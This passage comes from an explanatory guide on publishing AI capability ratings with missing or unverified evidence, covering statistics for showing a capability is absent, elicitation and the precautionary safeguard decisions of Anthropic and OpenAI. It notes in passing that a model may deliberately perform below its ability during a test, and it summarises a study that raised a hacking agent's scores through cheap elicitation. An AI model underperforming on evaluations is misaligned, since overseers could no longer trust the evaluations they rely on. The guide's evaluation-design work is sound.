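The 90-day period is a judgement, chosen because AI products change more often than chips do. If the developer confirms in writing that the released version is identical to the tested one, including its tools and computing budget, the rater can carry the score over as provisional until somebody retests the released version. Otherwise, the rater initially marks the released version as unknown, or as unverified if the developer has published its own result.

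If Cedar 4 reaches a limited preview and the city gets access, the entry might read:

> Cedar 4 was in limited preview on 2 March 2027. In our test that day, it found 150 of 200 planted overcharges (75%). The developer has not confirmed that the released version will be identical. This rating lapses on release, on any change to the preview, or on 31 May 2027, whichever comes first.

The lapsed rating should stay in the table's history with the reason it ended. MLPerf's practice of marking a result invalid is better here than deleting it, because the old number will still appear in articles and slides, and readers need a way to find out what happened to it. The history also shows how often a developer delivers what it previews, which the city should know before signing a contract that depends on Cedar 4.

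## Showing that a capability is absent

Buyers and governments sometimes need to know that a system can't do something. A city may want to be sure that an invoice checker can't pay suppliers on its own, and a government may want to be sure that a model can't help someone build a weapon. Showing that a capability is absent takes more evidence than showing that it is present, because a system can fail a test for many reasons other than lacking the capability.

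### What a failed test shows

If Cedar finds a planted overcharge, and a lucky guess is unlikely, Cedar can find overcharges at least some of the time. If it finds none, it may lack the capability, but the prompt may have been unclear, the laboratory may have left out a tool Cedar needed, or a safeguard may have blocked the answer. A model may also perform below its ability during a test.

How much a failure shows depends on how often a capable system would pass. Let π be the probability, before the test, that Cedar has the capability, and let *d* be the chance that it would pass if it did. If a system without the capability never passes, the probability that Cedar has it after a failure is

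π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

Suppose the probability π that a system has a capability is 50 percent before testing, and that a system without the capability never passes the test. A pass then raises the probability to 100 percent. A failure lowers it to 29 percent if the test is so poorly set up that a capable system passes only 60 percent of the time, and to 4.8 percent if a capable system would pass 95 percent of the time. Repeating the poor test won't lower the probability from 29 to 4.8 percent if every run uses the same unclear prompt.

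Refusals are a common cause of misleading failures. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that refusals could lower the model's scores on several biology tests. It therefore took some scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. But Anthropic suspects that the earlier version had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the final one, so a weakness found in testing may be smaller in the version that people use.

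### Upper limits after zero successes

Even a well-designed test can miss a capability that works only occasionally. If a system succeeds on a fraction *q* of attempts, the probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the success rate at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large *n* this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column below assumes that the true success rate equals the upper limit.

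| Failures, with no success | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 more tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

Fifty failures are convincing evidence against an invoice checker, because a product that finds at most 5.8 percent of overcharges is useless to the city. But someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can keep trying and may need only one success, provided they can recognise it. To bring the figure in the last column below 5 percent, an evaluator would need about 1,170 failures, or roughly 58 for every try the user gets.

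The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose Cedar misses all 200 planted overcharges because it can't open the file containing them. The laboratory has then observed one failure, not 200, and the upper limit for a single failure is 95 percent. Splitting the overcharges among many files and checking that Cedar can read each one would make the 200 results much more informative.

The formula also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that matter. If all 200 invoices are crumpled scans, the 1.5 percent limit applies only to crumpled scans, and Cedar might still do well on typed invoices. This assumption is especially hard to meet for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators usually test harmless or partial substitutes for the real task.

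Evaluators of advanced models often have far fewer than 50 attempts to judge from. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight attempts at a task of predicting how well RNA sequences work and designing new ones. If all eight had failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 31 percent. One of the eight attempts beat the best of 57 human participants at prediction. An evaluator who had run only four of those eight attempts would have had a 50 percent chance of missing that result.

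Anthropic's benchmark for that task compares the model's average with the top human score, so one exceptional attempt isn't enough to meet it. The average suits a buyer who will use whatever the model produces. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator should also report the best attempt.

### How much elicitation can raise a score

More attempts reduce the role of chance, but they can't make up for poor elicitation. Elicitation means getting a system's best performance through prompts, tools, training and repeated tries. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker with a small budget could improve an AI agent's score on a set of hacking exercises. They tried methods such as repeated attempts, revised prompts and further training on the agent's own successful runs. With eight hours on one high-end graphics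 chip, they raised the score by more than 40 percent of its starting value, so an agent that began at 50 percent would end above 70 percent.

The Mythos 5.1 system card includes a similar comparison for the RNA task. The basic version allowed two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The extended version allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and gave the model eight scored reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Three earlier models improved on all but one, where the effect was slight or negative. Anthropic changed the time, tokens and background material together, so the comparison can't show which helped. But a claim that the capability was absent, based on the basic version, would have been premature.

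Changes to the test software can have a large effect too, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, but they don't always raise scores. When Anthropic updated a test of virology knowledge to support newer models' settings for thinking and effort, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55. This reversed the order of the two models, though Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful.

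For models with downloadable weights, a claim of absence should also cover fine-tuning, because anyone with the weights can train the model further for a particular purpose. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its threshold for serious risk. This is much better evidence of absence than a test of the model as released, although a group with more money or better data might make the model more capable still.

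There is no accepted standard for how much elicitation is enough. Evaluators can check whether the last round of effort still raised the score. If doubling the budget added ten points, the evaluator hasn't found the system's limit and should report the score as a minimum.

### What a claim of absence has to state

"Cedar can't find overcharges" claims more than any test could show. The claim should include the following details.

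| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Version, including tools and safeguards | Readers apply the result to a later or less restricted version |
| Tasks, and the number of attempts at each | A failure on one kind of task passes for a general inability |
| Budget for time, computing and money | A user with a larger budget succeeds |
| Effort put into prompts, tools and training | A first try looks the same as a month of work |
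| Date of the test | Readers can't tell which updates and new methods came later |

METR's summaries of its recent tests are good examples to follow. In its report on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) stated that it had used five tasks over ten business days of access, and that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. On Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. It identified the snapshot it had tested, dated its observations to 23 September although it published them on 9 November, and referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. In both summaries, METR disclosed that it worked without payment and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

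The test date matters even when the model's name stays the same. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly runs a set of 542 biology prompts to see which ones models refuse. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rising from about 37 to 57 percent in early November. The model's knowledge of biology probably didn't increase that week. An evaluator who tested the product in October and counted refusals as failures could have reported an inability that disappeared within a month.

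If the laboratory does test Cedar, the entry might read:

In tests on 8 and 9 December 2026, Cedar 3.1 found none of 200 planted overcharges. Each was in a separate typed English invoice, and Cedar had one attempt at each, with its spreadsheet tool and a ten-minute limit. Two engineers spent a day improving the prompt on 20 practice invoices but did no fine-tuning. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1.5%. The capability is absent under these conditions.

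The city can act on that entry because it reports a test that Cedar failed, rather than relying on the developer's word, as "None" does. The AI Agent Index's "None found" doesn't report a failed test.

### When to treat a dangerous capability as present

Some capabilities are so dangerous that waiting for proof would be reckless. For these, an evaluator has to decide how likely the capability must be before the developer should act as if the model has it. Let *M* be the loss from missing a real capability, *F* the loss from a false alarm, and *p* the probability that the model has the capability.

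Treating it as absent has an expected cost of pM, and treating it as present has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The second is lower when

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If missing the capability is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. With a threshold of 5 percent, the poor test described earlier wouldn't justify treating the capability as absent, because it left a probability of 29 percent. The better test left a probability of 4.8 percent, which is just low enough.

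The formula assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevent only half, *M* has to be halved, and the threshold in the 19-to-1 case rises to 9.5 percent. The formula also treats the losses as if they all fell on one person. In practice, a false alarm mostly hurts customers and researchers, while a miss mostly hurts the public.

False alarms can lead companies to loosen their safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on the model by about 85 percent because too many harmless requests were triggering them. Anthropic kept the blocks on work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Narrower safeguards reduce *F*, which lowers the threshold, so a developer that blocks fewer harmless requests can justify being cautious about more models.

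### Precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic applied this kind of reasoning when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, defines capability thresholds and the safeguards each requires. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included classifiers (programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous content) and stronger protection against theft of the model.

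The policy requires Anthropic to apply the higher safeguards unless it has determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold, even if the model has not been shown to reach it. Anthropic made that determination for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model, but could not for Opus 4.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic still hadn't determined whether the model needed the Level 3 safeguards, and it noted that determining this takes longer as models approach a threshold. It activated the safeguards as a precaution and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold. It also wanted to practise using them before a model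 definitely needed them, which is a good reason regardless of Opus 4's abilities.

Anthropic made two claims of absence at the same time, concluding that Opus 4 didn't need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the ASL-3 threshold. A precautionary rule therefore doesn't have to put every model in the highest category.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its users. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a "High" level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this, but it treated the product as High and activated the matching safeguards. It did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model a month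 later.

Neither company attached a probability to its decision or estimated the costs. Outsiders can see that both were cautious, but can't tell what threshold either one used or whether it would use the same one again.

### Anthropic's judgements in autumn 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

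Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, mainly because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and shared several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. The judgement on Opus 5.5 is therefore no more reliable than the one on Mythos 5.1.

For Mythos 5.1, the evidence on CB-2 was mixed. The model did well on the automated tests, beating at least three-quarters of the human participants on the RNA task and outperforming a specialised biology model at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble. In a defensive exercise on crop disease, five biologists, each paired with an AI expert, used the model to plan a response to an engineered plant pathogen. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored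 one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise agreed that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. That is uncomfortably close to the definition of CB-2, although the specialists still caught technical details that the model had missed.

The claim of absence depends more on what experts saw when they tried to misuse the model. They reported that it made overoptimistic plans, sometimes misrepresented earlier research and rarely produced new ideas. Better prompting reduced some of these problems, but the model still rarely produced new ideas. Repeated, specific failures like these are more convincing than a low score because they show why the model falls short.

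However, the number of experts was small. On a scale where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert, two chemistry experts rated the model about 3 and a third rated it 0. If those three were a random sample, up to 63 percent of all such experts could still rate the model 4. The system card describes outside experts taking part in the tests, but no outside review of the overall conclusion. Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty and gave the model wider biology safeguards than Opus 5 had, without calling it CB-2. It later gave Opus 5.5 the same safeguards as Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1.

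Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In two 16-hour exercises, 27 of the 32 participants believed they couldn't have finished the task in time without the model. Graders estimated reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams had serious problems with the tools and the product, so the low scores may partly reflect poor elicitation.

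Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold, but he has doubts about the next model or the one after. Each release does a little better, Anthropic judges that the improvement isn't enough, and nobody outside the company knows what result would have been enough. Somebody may one day find a way around the models' usual failures, and Mowshowitz is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

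This is a strong criticism. Comparing a model with the previous one works well while progress is gradual, but small steps can add up to a large one, and a new way of using a model can raise its ability without a new release. Anthropic could answer part of the criticism by publishing, before it tests the next model, the results that would make it apply the CB-2 label. The benchmarks for its automated tests don't serve this purpose, because Anthropic treats those tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence. Mythos 5.1 exceeded at least one benchmark on each of the two automated tests relevant to CB-2 and still didn't get the label.

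Mowshowitz does dispute another of Anthropic's claims, that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's threshold for automated research. Anthropic had concluded that earlier models fell short partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Days before the November release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. An estimate that close to 2 can't rule out a doubling. Under the 5 percent rule, Anthropic should treat this part of the threshold as met unless its private data are much more precise or a false alarm would be unusually harmful.

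### Separating the safeguard decision from the rating

The main objection to a precautionary default is that it labels systems as having abilities they may not have. This can confuse readers. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, couldn't tell how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had.

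Deciding on safeguards is different from rating a capability. Anthropic can restrict a model because there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, and a rater can still record that nobody knows whether it is. The decision concerns one capability and its safeguards, so it doesn't justify entering the maximum score in an average.

Raters can tell a finding that a model has a capability from a precautionary decision to treat it as if it does only if developers keep the two apart in their documents, and they don't always. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the detailed section, Anthropic says it has "conservatively treated" such models as having them, and concludes from the automated tests that the model "may cross" the threshold. A rater who read only the summary would record the capability as present. The names add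 to the problem because "High" and "CB-1" sound like findings about the model, whereas "ASL-3" refers to a set of safeguards.

A rater also cannot infer a model's capability from its safeguards. Opus 4 had safeguards that it may not have needed, and Mythos 5.1 had wider biology safeguards without the CB-2 label. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, so one capability rating goes with two safeguard decisions. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations have to apply for it.

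A published table should give each its own column. Under the codes below, a developer's denial isn't enough to mark a dangerous capability absent.

| Model and date | Capability | Capability status | Safeguard decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Helping novices with weapons | Unknown (inconclusive) | ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Helping novices cause biological harm | Unknown (inconclusive) | Treated as High, as a precaution |
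| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Helping novices make known weapons | Unknown (inconclusive) | Treated as CB-1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Replacing specialists in developing new weapons | Unknown (developer judges it absent) | Not treated as CB-2, but wider biology safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Replacing specialists in developing new weapons | Unknown (developer judges it absent) | Not treated as CB-2; access by application |

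The two columns can then change at different times. If an independent laboratory showed that Opus 5.5 couldn't help a novice, the rater would change the capability's status to "absent" under the tested conditions, but Anthropic would still have to decide whether the result was strong enough to justify removing the safeguards.

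## Publishing ratings that contain unknown and unverified entries

When the city publishes its comparison, other buyers will copy figures from it into slides and emails. They could easily copy Alder's 81 percent without the note about how the laboratory got it. The city therefore has to decide which facts readers need, and print them right next to the number.

### What to print with a rating

Each entry needs the exact system version, the date of the test or search, the status code, the evidence level and the tester's name. The evidence level is needed because the status code doesn't show how much support an "unverified" claim has.

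An evaluator who publishes a total also needs to publish its coverage, its range and the rule for missing entries. Without the rule, a reader can't tell whether a total of 0.48 describes a weak system or a good one with four blanks that the evaluator counted as zero.

A benchmark's name is often too vague to print alone. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. On their Evaluation Cards website, which collects and annotates published results, that figure has a five-level path: the MATH family, Artificial Analysis's collection of benchmarks, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced-math portion and the accuracy metric. Someone who saw only "MATH" might compare the figure with a score on different problems.

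Each entry should also link to its evidence. Prabhakar and colleagues link every score in their comparison of national AI policies to the provision that supports it, so a reader who doubts a score can check that provision without repeating the search.

If there is room for only one line, the city could print "Alder 2.3: 81% (independently tested, November 2026)", so that anyone who copies the whole line also copies the version, the status and the date.

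### The AgentStripes reporting rules

Naik and colleagues have written an unusually complete set of reporting rules for AgentStripes. In their words, "a bare stripe count is not a result." A level has to come with:

- its range
- the versions of the method, the assessment software and the judge models
- the date of the assessment
- the evidence profile, which is the share of ratings at each evidence level
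- the assessor's party type

For an agent with 30 ratings, 12 from documentation and 18 from code, the profile would be 40 percent documentation and 60 percent code. A reader could see at once that none of the ratings came from running the agent.

The party type is "first" for the developer, "second" for an organisation that adopts the agent and "third" for someone independent of both. Developers may assess themselves if they label the result as first-party. But *FLARE-AI* uses "second party" for evaluators under contract. A test by the city's staff and a test that Alder's developer paid for could therefore both appear as "second-party", so it is safer to name the tester and say who paid.

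A result applies only to the exact code that the assessor examined, and it lapses with a new release. Ratings from actual runs also lapse if the agent uses a model over the internet and that model changes. This second rule is especially worth copying, because Alder's developer could switch to a cheaper model without changing the version number. A result older than twelve months needs a new assessment before anyone reuses it. That limit will rarely matter for a product with monthly releases, but it does apply to products that nobody updates.

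The developer may dispute any rating. The report then records the dispute, the assessor's response and any resulting change, so readers can judge the disagreement and the assessor can't quietly give in.

Naik and colleagues also advise against using the levels for public rankings, certification or deployment decisions, because no evidence yet supports those uses. However, they can't stop anyone from ranking 30 agents by their levels.

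### Four signals and two kinds of reader

Evaluation Cards add four signals to the published results. Reuel and colleagues designed them around concerns that came up in interviews with technical evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

| Signal | Question | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else re-run the test? | A flag and a list of the missing settings |
| Reporting completeness | How much of a 28-field record has content? | A score from 0 to 1 for each benchmark |
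| Provenance | Who reported the result, and what risks does the benchmark carry? | A label for developer or outsider, and any known risks |
| Comparability | Do scores differ between setups or between organisations? | A flag for gaps above 5 percent, with the settings that differ |

The completeness score measures only whether the fields have content, so a benchmark with 28 poor answers would score higher than one with 20 excellent ones.

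The site presents the same record in two modes. Research mode lists the technical details, such as "Scores diverge by 0.07 across different setups: Temperature, Shot Count". Summary mode, the default, is for regulators and other readers who need a quick answer. A missing prompt setting appears there as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each benchmark also gets short notes on what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The city could do the same by giving the council one plain sentence about Alder and giving the purchasing office the full settings. Both versions should come from one record, because otherwise someone will eventually correct only one of them.

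Evaluation Cards show omissions but give developers no letter grades, pass marks or ranking by completeness. This keeps partial records useful and gives developers little reason to fill fields with empty phrases. However, a developer that leaves everything out loses only the reader's confidence, and median completeness is just 10.7 percent. This policy is sensible for a reference site, but a buyer can go further and refuse to buy a system with incomplete documentation.

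### Labels for unverified results

MLCommons has more power over how people present its results because it owns the MLPerf trademark. Anyone who publishes an MLPerf result without submitting it for review must print "unverified" next to each score and add the statement "Result not verified by MLCommons Association." A comparison of verified and unverified results must also include a warning that the unverified ones may have used inconsistent methods. The footnotes must be legible, and where text accompanies an image, they must appear in the text, not inside the image.

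A company that breaks the rules has three business days to take the material down after MLCommons contacts it. MLCommons can also name the company publicly, refuse its future submissions or, if it keeps breaking the rules, permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

MLCommons is stricter about its safety benchmark. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid publishing any unofficial result. This keeps practice scores out of advertisements, but it also bars outside researchers from publishing bad results. The MLPerf approach is better for readers because they get the result with a warning about it.

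Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, labels evaluation scores with badges. Its *Evaluation Results*, which describes the feature as work in progress, lists four. "Verified" requires a digital token showing that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a particular testing program. "Community" marks a score that someone has proposed for a model's page but nobody has merged yet. A third badge links to the benchmark's leaderboard, and a fourth links to the evaluation logs or another source.

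None of the four badges identifies a score as the developer's own claim. A score proposed by an outsider gets a "community" badge, but a score the developer adds without a token gets no comparable warning. The only required details are the benchmark, the task and the score. If nobody enters a date, the site uses the date someone added the file, which could be months after the test.

According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, Evaluation Cards give a verified checkmark to results that an organisation submits through its own Hugging Face account. The checkmark protects readers against forged entries by confirming where the numbers came from, but a developer can earn it with a test that nobody else has repeated.

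| Label | What earns it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf "verified" | MLCommons reviewed the submitted result | Whether anyone but the company ran the test |
| Hugging Face "verified" | The test ran on Hugging Face's service | Who chose the test and started the run |
| Evaluation Cards checkmark | The organisation submitted its own data | Whether the result is right |

The label "unverified" can also mislead, because only members and test partners of MLCommons may submit results for review. Even a careful university team outside the consortium has to call its result unverified. A rater who copies any of these results should translate the label into the table's own codes. "Independently tested" is a better code than "verified" because it describes what somebody did.

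Some leaderboards for agents and chat models mark other problems. ARC Prize labelled GPT-6 Astra's two scores with the test software used for each, and Arena marks pre-release scores as "preliminary". Both marks are useful, but neither replaces a label showing who ran the test.

### Totals with unknown entries on the Red List

Conservation biologists have published totals with missing entries for decades. The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species by their risk of extinction. Its guidelines (IUCN, 2024) distinguish "Not Evaluated" species, which nobody has yet assessed against the criteria, from "Data Deficient" species, which assessors examined without finding enough information to judge the risk. IUCN notes that a Data Deficient species may be well studied in other ways. Similarly, an AI model can have 30 benchmark scores but none on invoices.

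Published tables can keep these cases apart without taking up much space. The summary of Finland's list, Laji.fi's *Species and Results*, has separate columns for Data Deficient, Not Evaluated and Not Applicable.

IUCN (2016) gives three figures for the share of species under threat. Let *E* be the number of evaluated species that still exist, *T* the number of those under threat, and *D* the number that are Data Deficient.

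| Estimate | Formula | Assumption about Data Deficient species | Mammals | Amphibians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | T / E | None is threatened | 22% | 32% |
| Best | T / (E − D) | They are threatened as often as the others | 25% | 42% |
| High | (T + D) / E | All are threatened | 36% | 56% |

IUCN recommends the best estimate for anyone who needs a single figure. It gives no percentages for a group when assessors have evaluated fewer than 80 percent of its known species. It marked reptiles, with 51 percent evaluated, as "Insufficient coverage". Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* (2026) keeps the 80 percent rule and states it alongside the republished data.

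The same formulas work for AI systems. Suppose 20 invoice products are on sale, and an evaluator wants to know how many can find at least 75 percent of overcharges. The evaluator has researched 18 and hasn't started on the other two. Independent tests show that seven of the 18 reach the standard and five don't. For four more, the only evidence that they reach it is the developer's claim, and the evaluator found no evidence for the last two of the 18.

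| Estimate | Only independent tests count | Developers' claims count too |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7/18 = 39% | 11/18 = 61% |
| Best | 7/12 = 58% | 11/16 = 69% |
| High | 13/18 = 72% | 13/18 = 72% |

The high figure is the same in both columns because it already counts every unsettled product as reaching the standard. Accepting the claims raises only the low and best figures, so the evaluator has to state which rule applies. All three figures leave out the two products that nobody has researched. Including them would change the bounds in the first column to 35 and 75 percent.

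The best estimate is riskier for AI products than for species, because developers may withhold poor scores. For a useful capability, the true share is therefore more likely to be below the best estimate than above it.

Another weakness is that a group can pass the 80 percent rule even when its best estimate comes from a single species. In 2016, one of the four horseshoe crab species was threatened and the other three were Data Deficient, so the low estimate was 25 percent and the best estimate was 100 percent. The group passed because assessors had looked at every species. An evaluator of AI systems should set a second minimum, for the share of systems with a settled result. In the example, that share is 12 of 18, or 67 percent, which is enough to print a best estimate as long as the range appears beside it.

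IUCN's headline figure is less careful than its tables. In its report on 2017 to 2020, IUCN (2024) said that 35,765 of the 128,918 species on the list, or 28 percent, were threatened. That calculation counts every Data Deficient species as not threatened, and it includes groups in which far too few species have been assessed to give the group its own percentage. The figure is correct for the list, but many readers will take it as the share of all species that are threatened.

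Changes in the published counts over time need a warning too. The number of threatened amphibians on the IUCN list rose from 157 in 2003 to 1,770 in 2004. IUCN cautions that such changes reflect more assessment work, not a real change in the number of species at risk. If the evaluator tests six more products next year and four reach the standard, the count will rise from seven to eleven even though no product has improved.

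### When two systems should share a rank

An evaluator should rank one system above another only when the evidence rules out the reverse order. When ratings are missing, the first system's lowest possible total must be higher than the second's highest possible total. Otherwise the two should share a rank.

Shared ranks get awkward with more than two systems. Here are four invented ones.

| System | Range of totals | Possible ranks |
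|---|---|---|
| Fir | 0.72 to 0.82 | 1 to 2 |
| Hazel | 0.60 to 0.80 | 1 to 3 |
| Larch | 0.55 to 0.65 | 2 to 3 |
| Oak | 0.30 to 0.50 | 4 |

Fir's range overlaps Hazel's, and Hazel's overlaps Larch's, but Fir is certainly ahead of Larch. No set of shared ranks can express all of this, so the solution is to print each system's best and worst possible ranks. The best is one plus the number of systems certainly ahead of the system, and the worst is the total number of systems minus the number certainly behind it. A buyer can see from the last column that Oak can be ruled out and that Hazel is the one most worth testing further.

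A different rule applies to ranges that come from chance in a test. When two such ranges overlap only slightly, the evaluator should calculate the range of the difference between the scores. Suppose a new product finds 176 of the laboratory's 200 overcharges, or 88 percent. Its 90 percent range is about 84 to 92, which overlaps Alder's range of 76 to 86, but chance is unlikely to have hurt Alder and helped the new product by that much at the same time. The difference is 7 points, with a 90 percent range of about 1 to 13, so the new product can rank first. Birch's adjusted range covers all of Alder's, so those two should share a rank until somebody tests Birch.

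### How reporting rules change what developers do

Developers read the rules of a public rating and adjust to them. A correction window, in which the rater sends developers draft entries and asks for corrections, is probably the easiest way to get more evidence. It worked well for the 2025 transparency index, but most companies in the AI Agent Index never replied. The rater should accept a correction only if the developer is willing to make it public. Otherwise the table will contain claims that no reader can check. The rater should still list any new claim in a public correction as unverified.

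Counting missing entries as zero encourages developers to publish more documentation, though not always useful documentation. A developer can raise its score by writing a page, which takes less effort than improving the product. This favours companies with large documentation teams, while a small developer may spend its limited spare time on paperwork instead of fixing the software.

If the rater instead leaves missing entries out of the average, a minimum coverage requirement limits how much a developer can gain by withholding poor results. Suppose a system has eight ratings of 0.7 and two of 0.2, averaging 0.60. If the rater ranks only systems with at least 80 percent coverage, the developer can withhold both low ratings and reach 0.70, but it can't withhold a third without dropping out of the ranking. The printed range, 0.56 to 0.76, would still show that ratings are missing. The rater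 can remove most of the remaining advantage by requiring every ranked system to have ratings for a few core capabilities.

According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a model's author can remove a disputed community score by closing the request that proposed it. This gets rid of mistakes and malicious entries quickly, but it also lets a developer delete an accurate score it dislikes. The AgentStripes rule is better for a public rating because it keeps the score in place with the objection beside it, which gives the developer a reason to explain what is wrong with the test.

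### A complete report card

The card below applies these rules to Alder. The total for the current version excludes the in-development entry because that entry belongs to a later version.

> This summary covers Alder 2.3 with its spreadsheet tool, using the city purchasing office's entries as of 4 December 2026. Alder finds about four in five overcharges on typed English invoices. We don't know how well it does on Spanish ones, and it failed our test on handwritten notes.

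| Capability | Printed entry |
|---|---|
| Finds overcharges on typed English invoices | Independently tested: 81% (162 of 200, 90% range 76% to 86%). A laboratory hired by the city ran the test in November 2026. |
| Finds overcharges on scanned invoices | Unverified: the developer reports 93% on its own test, in a document of August 2026. We found no independent test. |
| Finds overcharges on Spanish invoices | Unknown (none found): we searched in English and Spanish on 9 and 12 November 2026. The developer told us that it has not tested this. Alder may or may not have the capability. |
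| Reads handwritten delivery notes | Absent under the tested conditions: Alder read 0 of 50 notes correctly, with one attempt at each (95% upper limit 5.8%). The same laboratory ran the test in November 2026. |
| Asks for approval before paying an invoice | Not applicable: Alder 2.3 has no payment function. |
| Checks invoices against purchase orders | In development: the developer has announced this for Alder 3, due in March 2027. No score. |

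> Independent results cover 2 of the 4 applicable capabilities (50%). The total is between 20% and 70%, with all four capabilities weighted equally. The low figure counts the unverified and unknown entries as 0%, and the high figure counts them as 100%. If the developer's 93% is right, the range is 44% to 69%. The developer objects that the handwritten notes were illegible. The laboratory replied that two clerks had read all 50 correctly. The entry is unchanged. This card expires when the developer releases a new version or changes the underlying model, and on 4 December 2027 at the latest.
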